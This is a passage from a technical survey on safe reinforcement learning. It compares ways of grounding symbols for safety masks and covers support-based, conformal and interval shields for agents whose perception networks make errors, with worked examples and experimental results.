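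The last method worked very well in simple tests, where none of the near-perfect runs with the restricted architecture learned a shortcut. If the same network reads each of the three bits in the parity task, it can't flip them all without changing the parity, so only the correct reading remains. NSAM's gating function, by contrast, processes the entire Sudoku board at once. Sharing one digit reader across all cells would probably make its task easier.

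Training on several tasks also worked well. A program called DeepProbLog had to learn to recognise handwritten digits from the sums of pairs of digits, their products, or both. It scored 0 out of 100 for recognising digits when it learned only from sums, 37.6 when it learned only from products, and 99.8 when it learned from both.

Real driving images were much harder. In the BDD-OIA data set, the program had to recognise 21 facts about each scene and infer from them which of four actions, such as stopping or turning left, were appropriate. The entropy term in the table discourages the network from interpreting most images the same way.

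| Training | Score for actions | Score for facts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct actions only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| With entropy term | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| With labelled facts | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| With both | 68.3 | 61.7 |

The first program chose actions about as well as the others but was much worse at recognising the facts. Labels helped, even though some were wrong, but the program still recognised the facts poorly. A low violation rate is therefore weak evidence that a mask's symbols are correct.

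A model may lose even correct symbols with further training. In *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023), DeepProbLog learned good concepts for one task, then lost them while training on a second task that it could solve with a shortcut. An agent that keeps learning after deployment could likewise lose a distinction that its current rules don't require.

### Learning symbols from task rewards

If violations are too harmful or nobody can detect them, the agent may be able to learn the symbols from its rewards instead. *Neural Reward Machines* (2024) does this for tasks written in temporal logic, using an automaton that tracks the agent's progress. For example, an agent that has to fetch a pickaxe and then go to a door may have the automaton for this task but be unable to recognise pickaxes or doors. It learns to recognise them from its rewards.

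A network estimates the probability $p_j(s_t)$ that symbol $j$ is true in image $s_t$. The program then updates the probabilities of the automaton's states, written as a row vector $q_t$, with

$$q_t = \sum_j p_j(s_t)\, q_{t-1} T_j,$$

where the matrix $T_j$ contains the transitions for symbol $j$. From $q_t$ it predicts the reward. If the prediction is wrong, the error passes back through all the earlier steps and corrects the network's readings.

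A single reward at the end of the task provides little information. If the agent has to visit a pickaxe, lava and a door in any order, it learns from success only that the last cell contained one of the three. The 2024 method therefore also gives the agent smaller rewards for partial progress. Some ambiguity remains even with unlimited data, because swapping the pickaxe and the door doesn't change a task that allows any order. There are 3,125 ways to map five symbols onto each other. On average, 27.3 of these maps, including the correct one, fitted the tasks in which the agent only had to visit things. For tasks that also required it to avoid something, the average was 6.

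In *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization*, Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues (2026) drop the rewards for partial progress and train on 10,000 different tasks. The agent receives 1 for completing a task, −1 for making it impossible and 0 otherwise. A map from observations to symbols that happens to fit one task usually fails on another, as with the sums and products of digits.

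In a grid world inspired by Minecraft, the network learned the symbols within a million steps, 5 per cent of the training time. The agent using these learned symbols had an average return of 1.000 on tasks without avoidance rules and 0.990 on tasks with them, compared with 1.000 and 0.992 for an agent given the true symbols. In a second environment, where the agent moved continuously between coloured zones, the network was more than 95 per cent accurate. The agent solved the tasks without avoidance rules but failed those with them. The agent given the true symbols failed them too, so recognising the symbols can't have been the main problem.

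In the grid world, the network learned faster and more reliably from the avoidance tasks because failures provided additional information. This method therefore also depends on accidents if the things to avoid are dangerous. Exactly one of its symbols is true at any time, and that symbol describes where the agent is, but a mask would need to recognise the lava before the agent reaches it.

### Language models as a source of concepts

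*GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2025) uses large language models to define some spatial relations, such as "left of the ladder", in Atari games. The language model writes a short program that takes the relative position of two objects and returns a truth value. A small neural network then learns its own version of the relation from the game's rewards, while an additional loss penalizes it for deviating from the program. This loss can shrink during training, which lets the network adapt the relation to the game.

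Without this adaptation, the language models' definitions were often unsuitable. In Kangaroo, for example, being left of a ladder is useful only when the player is on the same platform as the ladder. The table shows scores averaged over three runs in simplified versions of the games without enemies.

| Definition of the relations | Kangaroo | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|
| Written by experts | 3,683 | 983 |
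| Written by Claude 4 Sonnet, unchanged | 910 | 559 |
| Learned from rewards only | 1,280 | 953 |
| Learned from rewards and Claude's definition | 3,625 | 981 |

The combination nearly matched the experts, but some of the learned relations were still wrong. One network treated a ladder on a different platform as if it were on the player's own. Another learned a version of "on the ladder" that favoured the top platform, probably because reaching the top earns so many points.

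The second error shows why it is risky to learn a safety mask's symbols from rewards. If a forbidden action brings a high reward, training will favour interpretations of the scene in which that action looks permitted. NSAM avoids this because its gating function learns only from the violation labels. GRAIL also has easier inputs than NSAM, since it gets the positions of all objects from the game's memory and doesn't have to find them in the image.

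Vision-language models, which process images as well as text, could label the scene directly. *VLM-AR3L* (2026) measured how reliable such labels are for reinforcement learning. For each task, several models were shown 100 pairs of images and had to pick the image closer to the goal, where guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The best model overall, Gemini 2.0 Flash, was more than 70 per cent accurate on every task. These labels compare progress rather than state true-or-false facts. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do considerably better. But if a mask had to rely on a single label per decision, even 90 per cent accuracy would mean a mistake in about one decision in ten.

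Some recent work on robots still avoids the problem by taking the facts from the simulator. *StructRL* (2026) trains robots to follow instructions in ordinary language, such as putting a bowl in a drawer and closing it. To determine whether the robot has grasped an object, the program checks the simulator's state to see whether the gripper is holding it. The program discards any step that has no such check.

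## Safety guarantees when the perception network makes errors

A controller that is provably safe with perfect perception can lose its guarantee once a neural network supplies the readings. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) gives the example of a car that leaves its lane because its lane detector fails in fog. Some guarantees can still hold if the shield has a model of the network's errors. Their strength depends on whether that model covers only which errors are possible or also how often they occur.

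### Beliefs about a hidden state

The standard model for such tasks is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which the agent receives an observation $o$ with probability $Z(o \mid s)$ instead of seeing the state $s$. For a car, $s$ might be whether there is an obstacle ahead, and $o$ the network's report, "obstacle" or "clear". The probabilities $Z$ describe the camera and the network together, so there is no need to model how a scene turns into pixels.

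The agent's belief $b$ gives each state a probability based on all past actions and observations. After action $a$ and observation $o$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

$$b'(s') = \frac{Z(o \mid s') \sum_s P(s' \mid s,a)\, b(s)}{\sum_{s''} Z(o \mid s'') \sum_s P(s'' \mid s,a)\, b(s)}.$$

The sum in the numerator predicts where the action leads, and $Z$ gives more weight to states that are likely to produce this observation.

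Suppose the car gives an obstacle ahead a probability of 0.2. The network reports "clear" with probability 0.05 if there is an obstacle and 0.95 if there is none. After a report of "clear", the probability that the road is free is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.95}{0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.05} \approx 0.987.$$

A shield that requires 98 per cent safety would let the car drive on. But this calculation treats the two error rates as exactly known, although they are estimated from a limited number of images.

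### Support-based shields

Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, use a shield that doesn't need error rates. It tracks only the belief support, the set of states that are still possible. After each step, the shield computes which states the action could have led to and removes those that could not have produced the new observation.

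The shield only needs to track the support of the agent's belief, which is the set of states the belief considers possible. The exact probabilities don't matter because the safety specification tolerates no risk, so if the agent can stay safe from one belief, it can stay safe from every belief with the same support. Before training, a program computes a winning region, the set of supports from which the agent can stay safe. The shield permits an action only if every support that could follow is also in this region. For rules that only forbid something, the model may include transitions that the real environment lacks, as with an ordinary worst-case shield.

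Carr and colleagues tested the shield in six grid worlds. In one of them, Obstacle, the agent is unsure where it starts and how far each move takes it, and it can only observe whether it has hit a trap or reached the exit. Averaged over the six tasks, an agent trained with a simple policy-gradient method broke the specification in 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes without a shield and in none with one. Giving the agent the list of possible states without blocking any actions did not keep it safe. When the researchers switched the shield off after 1,000 episodes, the agent committed 1,867 violations, compared with 27 when they phased it out.

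Shielded agents can do worse because the shield guards against even very unlikely dangers. In Refuel, a rover has to cross a grid without running out of fuel, and the shield sends it back to recharge whenever it might otherwise get stranded. When episodes were very short, unshielded agents did better because they risked getting stranded.

The sensors in these tests followed hand-written rules that made many readings impossible, but a neural network can misread almost anything. In the car example, the network can report "clear" even when an obstacle is present, so no number of "clear" reports removes the obstacle from the support, and the shield never lets the car drive on.

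The number of supports can also grow exponentially with the number of states. With 16 states there are up to 65,535 supports, and each additional state roughly doubles that maximum. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) builds the shield from connected parts to limit how many states a support can contain.

### Conformal shields

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* uses a statistical method called conformal prediction to replace the network's single state estimate with a set of possible states. The method needs calibration images whose true states are known and that were not used to train the network. Each image gets a score that is high if the network gave the true state a low probability, such as one minus that probability. With $N$ calibration images and a permitted error rate $\alpha$, the threshold is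 the $\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th smallest score. The paper's case study had 825 images available for calibration, so for an error rate of 5 per cent the threshold would be the 785th smallest score. For a new image, the set contains every state that scores no higher than the threshold.

The set of states predicted for a new image contains the true state with probability at least $1-\alpha$, provided that the new image and the calibration images are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, as when all of them are independent draws from the same source. The shield permits an action only if an ordinary shield, built for perfect perception, would permit it in every state in the set. For example, a car may drive on if the set is {clear}, but not if it is {clear, obstacle}.

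The guarantee is an average over all images, which can hide errors in the cases that matter most. Suppose 20 per cent of images contain an obstacle. A network that always recognises a free road but misses a quarter of the obstacles is right 95 per cent of the time, so prediction sets containing only the network's answer would satisfy a 95 per cent guarantee.

The paper aims to guarantee that any single permitted action would, with probability $1-\alpha$, keep the risk within the limit if perception were perfect from then on. It does not establish this guarantee, because the calibration images come from an agent that acts at random without a shield. It also leaves a guarantee for whole runs to future work.

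### Interval shields

In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) keep the probabilities but allow for errors in estimating them. They use labelled images to count how often the network gives each possible report for each true state, then compute a Clopper–Pearson confidence interval for each rate. These intervals are valid for any sample size.

In the car example, suppose the network reports "clear" for 7 of 140 images with an obstacle and for 133 of 140 images without one. The 95 per cent intervals for the two rates are then about [0.02, 0.10] and [0.90, 0.98]. The worst case combines the highest rate of missed obstacles with the lowest rate of correct "clear" reports:

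$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.90}{0.8 \times 0.90 + 0.2 \times 0.10} \approx 0.973.$$

With a threshold of 0.98, the shield now blocks the car, although it let the car drive on when the calculation used exact rates. Ten times as many images with the same share of errors would narrow the intervals enough for the shield to let the car drive on again.

Over several steps, the shield keeps a lower and an upper bound on the probability of each state. These bounds form an envelope around all beliefs that fit the observations. After each report, a program computes new bounds that allow for any belief in the old envelope and any error rates within the intervals. The exact set of possible beliefs soon becomes too complicated to compute, so the program solves simpler linear problems instead. The resulting envelope may be too wide, but it never leaves out a possible belief. The shield permits action $a$ if

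$$\min_{b \in \hat{\mathcal{B}}}\ \sum_{s\,:\,a \in \Omega(s)} b(s) \ \ge\ \beta,$$

where $\hat{\mathcal{B}}$ is the envelope, $\Omega(s)$ the set of actions that an ordinary shield permits in state $s$, and $\beta$ the threshold.

Scarbro and Mangal prove that the agent stays safe for a run of $H$ steps with probability at least $(\beta\gamma)^H$ if every action in $\Omega(s)$ keeps it in the safe region with probability at least $\gamma$ and the true error rates lie within the intervals. The bound shrinks quickly as $H$ grows. With $\beta = 0.95$ and $\gamma = 1$, it is only 36 per cent for 20 steps, and raising it to 99 per cent would require a $\beta$ of 0.9995.

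The confidence intervals for the perception network's report probabilities must all be correct at once, as with intervals for transition probabilities. With 16 states and 16 possible reports, 95 per cent confidence in all 256 intervals requires about 99.98 per cent confidence in each.

| | Support-based | Conformal | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | possible transitions and readings | ordinary shield, labelled images | ordinary shield, transition probabilities, labelled images for each state |
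| Information used | all past readings | current image only | all past readings |
| Permits an action if | it is safe whichever possible state is the true one | it is safe in every state in the set | its worst-case safety reaches $\beta$ |
| Guarantee | no violations | the set contains the true state with probability $1-\alpha$ | the run is safe with probability $(\beta\gamma)^H$ |
| Car after "clear" | blocked | depends on the image | blocked at $\beta = 0.98$ |

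### When uncertainty blocks every action

Within its winning region, a worst-case shield that knows the true state always allows at least one action, but it may have to block every action when the state is uncertain. Suppose an aircraft rolls forward at every step and can only choose whether to steer left, steer right or go straight. If it may be close to either edge of the taxiway, steering left is unsafe in one case and steering right is unsafe in the other. Going straight may be unsafe in both cases if the nose points outwards. This is called being stuck, and a car that can safely stand still avoids it.

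Conformal and interval shields can lead an agent into a state where no action is certain to be safe, because the ordinary shield they build on is computed as if the agent will later know the true state. For example, a robot that can't turn back may be approaching a fork with a pit on one side, while its camera cannot show which side. The ordinary shield permits the approach wherever the pit is, since a robot that knows its location can take the other branch. But at the fork, this robot still doesn't know which branch is safe. A support-based shield would block the approach, because its winning region takes the robot's future uncertainty into account. Scarbro and Mangal chose not to compute their shield this way because doing so with ranges of probabilities scales poorly.

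*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* suggests that a stuck agent could take another reading, stop, or alert a human operator. In the car example, if the network reports "clear" a second time, worst-case safety rises from 0.973 to 0.997 and the shield lets the car drive on.

However, this calculation assumes that errors in successive images are independent given the true state, and detector errors often persist from one image to the next. Suppose that after missing an obstacle once, the network misses it again 90 per cent of the time. The correct worst case after two reports is still 0.973, but the shield computes 0.997. The intervals do not protect against this, because 90 per cent lies far outside them.

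### Tests on four tasks

Scarbro and Mangal compared several shields on four tasks:

- **TaxiNet** (16 states, 16 possible readings): an aircraft has to follow the centre line of a taxiway. A neural network estimates its position and heading from camera images, and the error rates come from real data.
- **Obstacle** (50 states, 3 readings): a version of the grid world described above.
- **CartPole** (82 states, 82 readings): a cart has to balance a pole, and a trained network reads the state.
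- **Refuel** (344 states, 29 readings): a harder version of the earlier task, in which the agent cannot directly observe a crash or an empty tank.

A deep Q-network trained without a shield proposed the actions, so the experiment tested trained policies, not safety during training. Each setting had 200 runs of 15 to 30 steps. The "single belief" shield treats the estimated error rates as exact. The "sampled interval" shield tracks 500 sample beliefs instead of the full envelope, which is faster but has no guarantee. For each shield with a threshold, the table uses the threshold that led to the fewest failures. The numbers are percentages of runs that failed, got stuck and finished safely.

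| Shield | TaxiNet | Obstacle | CartPole | Refuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support-based | 9 / 91 / 0 | 1 / 99 / 0 | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 | too large |
| Single belief | 35.5 / 15.5 / 49 | 16 / 52.5 / 31.5 | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 | 0 / 84 / 16 |
| Sampled interval | 26.5 / 26.5 / 47 | 8.5 / 86 / 5.5 | 0.5 / 0 / 99.5 | 0 / 100 / 0 |
| Interval | 25.5 / 21.5 / 53 | 5.5 / 80.5 / 14 | too slow | too slow |

In CartPole, a single reading almost identifies the state, so the choice of shield hardly matters. In TaxiNet, there was no support from which the support-based shield could guarantee the aircraft's safety, and it blocked nearly every run. Its few failures may have occurred because it was built from estimated error rates, which are zero for any misreading absent from the data, while the tests allowed such misreadings.

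The interval shield reduced failures in TaxiNet and Obstacle, but a quarter of the TaxiNet runs still failed. Scarbro and Mangal attribute this to the noisy readings, since a shield cannot recover information that the camera and network did not provide. The guarantee held but was of little practical use. At the threshold in the table, at least 12 per cent of TaxiNet runs were guaranteed to avoid failure, and 74.5 per cent did.

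Small differences in the table may be due to chance. In TaxiNet, the interval shield failed more often with a stricter threshold of 0.95 (34 per cent of runs) than with 0.90. The ranking also depends on how bad getting stuck is compared with failing. With a threshold of 0.90, the single-belief shield finished 63 per cent of TaxiNet runs safely, more than the interval shield did at any threshold, but 36 per cent failed. In Refuel, a simple shield that used only the current reading finished 97 per cent of runs safely and failed in 3 per cent.

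The researchers also searched the intervals for the error rates that caused the most failures. Under these rates, the interval shield's best result in TaxiNet was a 27 per cent failure rate and a 34.5 per cent stuck rate.

In TaxiNet, which has only 16 states, each decision took 9.4 microseconds with the single-belief shield, 21 milliseconds with the sampled version and 83 milliseconds with the full interval shield. The full interval shield can therefore make about 12 decisions per second. In Refuel, even the sampled version took 384 milliseconds per decision.

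A separate comparison with the conformal shield used TaxiNet's dynamics and simulated images:

| Shield | Failed | Stuck | Finished safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal, 99.5% coverage | 12.5% | 85.5% | 2% |
| Conformal, 95% coverage | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| Single belief | 47% | 15% | 38% |
| Interval | 32% | 46% | 22% |

The conformal shield avoided failures mainly by blocking almost every action. At 95 per cent coverage, its set of possible states can omit the true state 5 per cent of the time. If these misses are independent, the chance of at least one in 20 steps is 64 per cent. The shield also ignores earlier images, which the other two shields use to rule out unlikely states. In its original case study, the conformal shield with 95 per cent coverage did better than an ordinary shield that relied on the network's single estimate of the state.

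### When the policy changes what the network sees

Conformal guarantees can fail when the policy changes, even if the network, the camera and the lighting stay the same. Suppose a network is right 99 per cent of the time in the middle of the taxiway and 80 per cent near the edges. If the aircraft spends 95 per cent of its time in the middle while engineers collect the calibration images, the network is right in about 98 per cent of them. If the aircraft spends half its time near the edges under a new policy, accuracy falls to 89.5 per cent. The coverage guarantee no longer holds because the new images are not exchangeable with the old ones.

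In reinforcement learning, every policy update can change which states the agent visits, and so can the shield, because it blocks actions. The perception network may then receive images that differ from those used for calibration, in which case the safety guarantee may no longer hold. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* proposes collecting new images with the shielded agent, recalibrating and repeating, but does not test whether this restores the guarantee.

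Interval shields have the advantage of estimating the perception network's error rates separately for each state, so the rates do not depend on how often the agent visits that state. Support-based shields do not use error rates. The rates in an interval shield are fully independent of the agent's behavior only if the state includes everything that affects the errors. For example, if "near the left edge" covers a range of distances and the network makes more errors at the closest ones, a policy that drives closer to the edge will still raise the error rate for that state.

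In *Perceive With Confidence*, Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) make conformal prediction independent of the policy. Their four-legged robot must avoid chairs, which a detector marks with boxes. For each calibration room, they determine how much the boxes must grow to cover all the chairs from every sampled viewpoint. Because the calibration covers whole rooms rather than single images, the guarantee holds whatever route the robot takes. In 100 simulated test rooms, the share of rooms with a missed obstacle stayed within the chosen limit, while a method that averaged over viewpoints exceeded every limit they tried. The guarantee requires that the obstacles stay still and that new rooms resemble the calibration rooms.

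When people react to the agent, their behaviour also depends on its policy. A pedestrian may cross in front of a slow car but wait for a fast one. In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) study how this dependence affects errors in predicting a pedestrian's path. Before each policy update, their method widens the safety margin by the largest change the update could cause in that path. This requires a safe initial policy and a known limit on how strongly people react.

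Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, recalibrate after each change instead. They prove that this process converges if changes in the margin have a weak enough effect on people's behaviour. In simulations, their method improved success rates by up to 9.6 per cent over other conformal methods. A third option is to give more weight to calibration data that the new policy is likely to encounter. According to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), this approach has seen limited practical use because such weights are hard to compute for high-dimensional data.

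### New lighting and scenery

A change in lighting can alter the error rates within each state, which affects all three kinds of shield. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) report that TaxiNet estimated the aircraft's heading correctly in 91 per cent of bright images but only 54 per cent of dark ones. Shadows can also cause errors. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) found that TaxiNet worked very well at noon but irregularly on cloudless afternoons. The irregularities disappeared when the researchers turned off shadows in the simulator.

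When conditions change, a support-based shield keeps its guarantee if its model already includes every misreading that the new conditions can cause. A conformal shield loses its guarantee because the new images don't resemble the calibration images. An interval shield keeps its guarantee only if the new error rates still lie within the intervals.

The confidence intervals measure the uncertainty from having a limited number of images. They do not account for conditions missing from the data, although Scarbro and Mangal present them as protection against changes in the error rates. Collecting more daytime images makes the intervals narrower and therefore less likely to include the error rates at night. Suppose the network in the car example misses 40 per cent of obstacles after dark. The true probability that the road is free after a "clear" report is then 0.905, while the shield still computes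 a worst case of 0.973.

Watson and colleagues build a separate model of the network's errors for each condition, such as bright or dark, and use these models to calculate an upper bound on the probability of failure when conditions change in any order. Their method checks a complete system in advance and does not block actions. A shield could use the same models by assuming the worst of the modeled conditions, which would make it more cautious, or by detecting the current condition, which could introduce another error. Neither approach would cover a condition, such as fog, for which no images had been collected.

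### Labels, dynamics and the number of states

Conformal and interval shields need images labelled with the true state. The conformal case study used 5,500 images from a robot simulator, which recorded the robot's exact position with each image. The interval shield needs enough labelled images of every state, including dangerous ones that are hard to photograph safely. These labels can also reveal symbols with the wrong meaning, which learning from violations alone may miss.

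All three methods assume known dynamics. A support-based shield needs only the set of possible transitions, but the other two build on an ordinary shield and usually also need transition probabilities.

The methods also need a small number of states. The full interval shield worked with 50 states but was too slow with 82. A conformal shield needs an entry for every possible set of states, and the number of sets doubles with each additional state. Computing entries only for sets that occur can reduce the number of entries. The interval guarantee does not cover the error from dividing continuous quantities into coarse steps, such as the five positions and three headings in TaxiNet.
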